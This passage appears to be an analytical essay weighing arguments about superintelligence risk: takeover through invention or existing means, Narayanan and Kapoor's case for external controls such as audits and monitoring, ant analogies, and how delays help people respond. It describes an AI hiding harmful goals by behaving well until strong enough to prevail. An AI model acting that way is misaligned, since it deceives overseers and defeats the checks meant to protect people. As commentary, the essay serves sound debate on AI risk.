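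The historical examples Yudkowsky and Soares give are mixed. Better methods let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years of the Human Genome Project, but the project still took 13 of its planned 15 years and 90 per cent of its $3 billion budget. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that general relativity went eight years without a test on new data, and that this held up no real progress because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein predicted half as much bending of starlight as he did in 1915. He corrected the figure by working on the theory, before anyone had measured the bending, which supports their point better than the wait does.

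*How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that even a small advantage can be decisive, and cites the Spanish conquest of the Americas. But when Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had roughly a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had recently killed many of the defenders. The conquest is better evidence for the existing-means argument, because Cortés won largely with his allies' armies.

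They expect AI's advantages to be much larger than this. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if matching one neural signal took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. That speed would matter a great deal in a contest over computer networks, but much less in a race to build factories.

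*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* compares a superintelligence with Magnus Carlsen, who could start without a rook and still beat most players. As in Leela's games without a queen, the stronger player wins by exploiting mistakes, and people in a conflict also make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to be omniscient, and they doubt it could calculate exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. But they say that anyone who spots a flaw in its plan should expect it to have spotted the flaw too. This follows if the gap in intelligence is very large, but an AI with the uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe might still have blind spots that people could use.

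Reviewers including Clara Collier, in the magazine Asterisk, and the philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities without properly arguing for one. If AI improves gradually, people can learn to control weak systems and apply the lessons to slightly stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the lessons may fail when an AI first becomes able to take over, because nobody can safely test them on such an AI. This is a real difficulty at any pace, but slower progress would make the last safe test more like the real situation.

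Other critics reject the premise. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport writes that he will worry about paddocks for tyrannosaurs once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also says that none of the things required for superintelligence to threaten humanity has appeared, and that the real danger is the power technology companies already have. These objections were more persuasive in December 2025 than they are now. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis and chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts, so it already exceeds people at some very demanding intellectual work. The worry about companies also resembles the existing-means argument, which requires somebody to put a great deal of power within AI's reach.

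### Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people can keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people mostly in control. They argue that the thing to measure is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence, and that humans gained power through their tools, without any great change in their brains.

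AI is itself one of these tools, so they compare AI with people who use AI rather than people working alone. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting elections, because chance decides so much of the result. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, it would be hard for an AI to gain power through persuasion.

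Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A bank can refuse to let an AI make payments, however well the AI is programmed. Companies can also audit an AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, and give it access only to what each task requires.

This separation of intelligence from power is a good objection to the invention argument, whose proponents often infer power from intelligence without explaining how one leads to the other. It is less effective against the existing-means argument, in which people give AI the power themselves. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor stresses that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices. But people might make those choices. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on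 AI are, "and should be", external, but "should be" is a recommendation, and a company may ignore it if its rivals gain by giving AI more freedom.

Power can also pass to AI without any single system outwitting everyone. Dwarkesh Patel, in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, points out that physicists don't run the world, and that presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete other companies in ordinary ways. One reader replies that this isn't reassuring, because AIs can copy themselves and share memories, which lets them cooperate more easily than people.

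The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the least cautious users will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most such use is mundane, and that in another survey only about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Neither figure measures how much authority organisations have given AI since then.

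The AI Futures Project accepts that audits and monitoring can control AI that is close to human ability, and thinks this could provide valuable time. It doubts that they would work against a much more capable AI, just as a good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a national intelligence service. It also responds to the objection that intelligence has no single scale, which would make superintelligence an incoherent idea. It replies that size has no single scale either. Whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on how size is measured, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. This is a fair reply about ranking, but it leaves open how much power an AI would gain from greater intelligence.

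Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself recursively. Jack Clark forecasts that an AI will probably be able to build a better version of itself by the end of 2028. His forecast therefore matters to their view too, even though they expect the external limits to hold.

### Anthills and indifference

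In arguments about risk, the comparison with ants is often a warning about indifference. In the best-known example, from 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, it is "too bad for the ants".

This version of the argument assumes far less than the claim that a superintelligence could overcome nearly any limit. The builders use familiar methods and known physics, and the ants die because the builders want the valley and give the ants no weight. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such arguments assume that intelligence does not bring benevolence, whereas a tradition going back to Kant links reason with morality. Hawking's example somewhat supports the assumption, since intelligent people with strong moral views still drown ants. In *Killing the ants*,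 Carlsmith describes ordinary life as full of such harm, because we let things suffer or die while we attend to something else.

Unlike ants, which had no part in designing humans, people train AI and can try to make it care about them. The comparison leaves out this important difference. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can do this reliably, but the comparison provides no evidence about whether they can.

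In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023), the founder of AI Impacts, questions another use of the comparison. When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, others reply that humans don't trade with ants. Grace thinks this is because we can't communicate with ants. Robin Hanson made much the same point in 1998, but Grace also tries to work out what the ants could earn.

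A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, so she supposes they would work for $5. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. From the time a colony takes to strip a carcass, she estimates it could move 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, which she guesses weigh less than 50 grams. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes or look for leaks in walls, and we can't force them to do most of this work. Even a simple message, such as an offer of honey if they leave the house, would benefit both sides. AI will be able to talk to us, so this communication barrier won't exist.

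Grace admits that people might eventually have less to offer AI than ants have to offer us, because ants can do things we can't. The economic principle of comparative advantage partly answers this concern. Even if an AI is better at everything, it can gain by leaving people the work where its lead is smallest and spending its own time on something more valuable.

However, people also take up resources. A commenter on *agi will not make labor worthless* points out that an AI could use whatever keeps a person alive to produce more AI labour. Suppose the land that feeds one person could power computers that do $1,000 of work a day, while the person does $20 of work. As long as people own the land, both sides can gain by trading. If the AI can take the land, replacing the person is worth $980 a day. Grace is right that force is a poor way to get work out of ants, but Hawking's builders want the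 ants' valley rather than their work.

Geoffrey Irving's post *People vs. ants* rejects the idea that superintelligent beings would have no interest in talking to us. If ants could talk, he writes, thousands of biologists would spend much of their time talking to them. This is probably true, but other people would be building the dam that floods the anthill. Scientists have studied gorillas closely for decades while others cleared the forests where gorillas live. A curious AI might also be satisfied with talking to only a few people.

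Talking ants could still protect themselves in ways real ants can't, such as warning the builders, making an agreement with them or asking other humans to object. Irving notes that people already campaign for the rights of animals that cannot speak. He expects any meeting with a higher intelligence to be so new that simple analogies won't apply, which is a reason to distrust comforting analogies as well as frightening ones.

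### What people can do with a delay

Slow experiments help people only if people use the time to respond. Suppose an AI needs eight rounds of tests to develop a dangerous technology and each round takes three months, so it finishes in two years. If people take 18 months to notice and another year to agree on a response and carry it out, they are six months too late. If each round takes six months instead, they have 18 months to spare. Physical experiments may also make the project easier to notice, because they need laboratories, materials and staff.

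*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that the need for experiments could delay nanobots considerably, but it doesn't conclude that people can stop worrying about an AI's goals. An AI with harmful goals would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so a decade of good behaviour would be only weak evidence that it was safe. Organisations would probably come to depend on it more during that decade, which would strengthen the argument that it could cause a catastrophe with existing means, even while the need for experiments delayed new inventions.

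A process that is slow by the standards of the singularity can also be very fast for governments. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated robot factories could then double in number about once a year. At that rate, a million robots would become eight billion, roughly one per person, in 13 years. The estimate is uncertain, and according to Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates*, almost nobody has worked out how quickly AI could build particular technologies. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that could double in weeks if robot labour were abundant. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if change came this fast, institutions would have no time for slow trial and error.

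Hard limits protect people only if they stop an AI before it becomes dangerous. Davidson and colleagues expect progress in software, chip design and chip production to level off eventually, perhaps long before it reaches physical limits. But an AI that stays far below those limits could still be much more capable than humans. Humans can already fight a nuclear war, so at least one kind of catastrophe is possible well within the laws of nature.

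Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. Nobody has a scale for measuring either, but made-up numbers can show why delay can matter. If AI's capability rises by 10 points a year and people's control by 6, the gap grows by 4 points a year. If slow experiments cut the rise in capability to 5 points, the gap shrinks by 1 point a year. The delay helps only if research on control doesn't slow down too and the gap wasn't already dangerous.

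People also disagree about how to use the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to stop superintelligence development worldwide. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, objects that many such defences would concentrate power in companies and governments. He would rather let AI spread widely, so that its shocks come gradually, and make society more resilient, for example by protecting a free press and training workers. The existing-means argument gives some support to both positions, since wide use could make everyone depend on AI and a ban could put it in very few hands.

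The AI Futures Project argues that basic precautions are worth taking even if the danger is 25 or 100 years away. Among other examples, it points out that some bacteria now resist almost all antibiotics, partly because doctors prescribed the drugs too freely decades ago, when there was still plenty of time to be careful.
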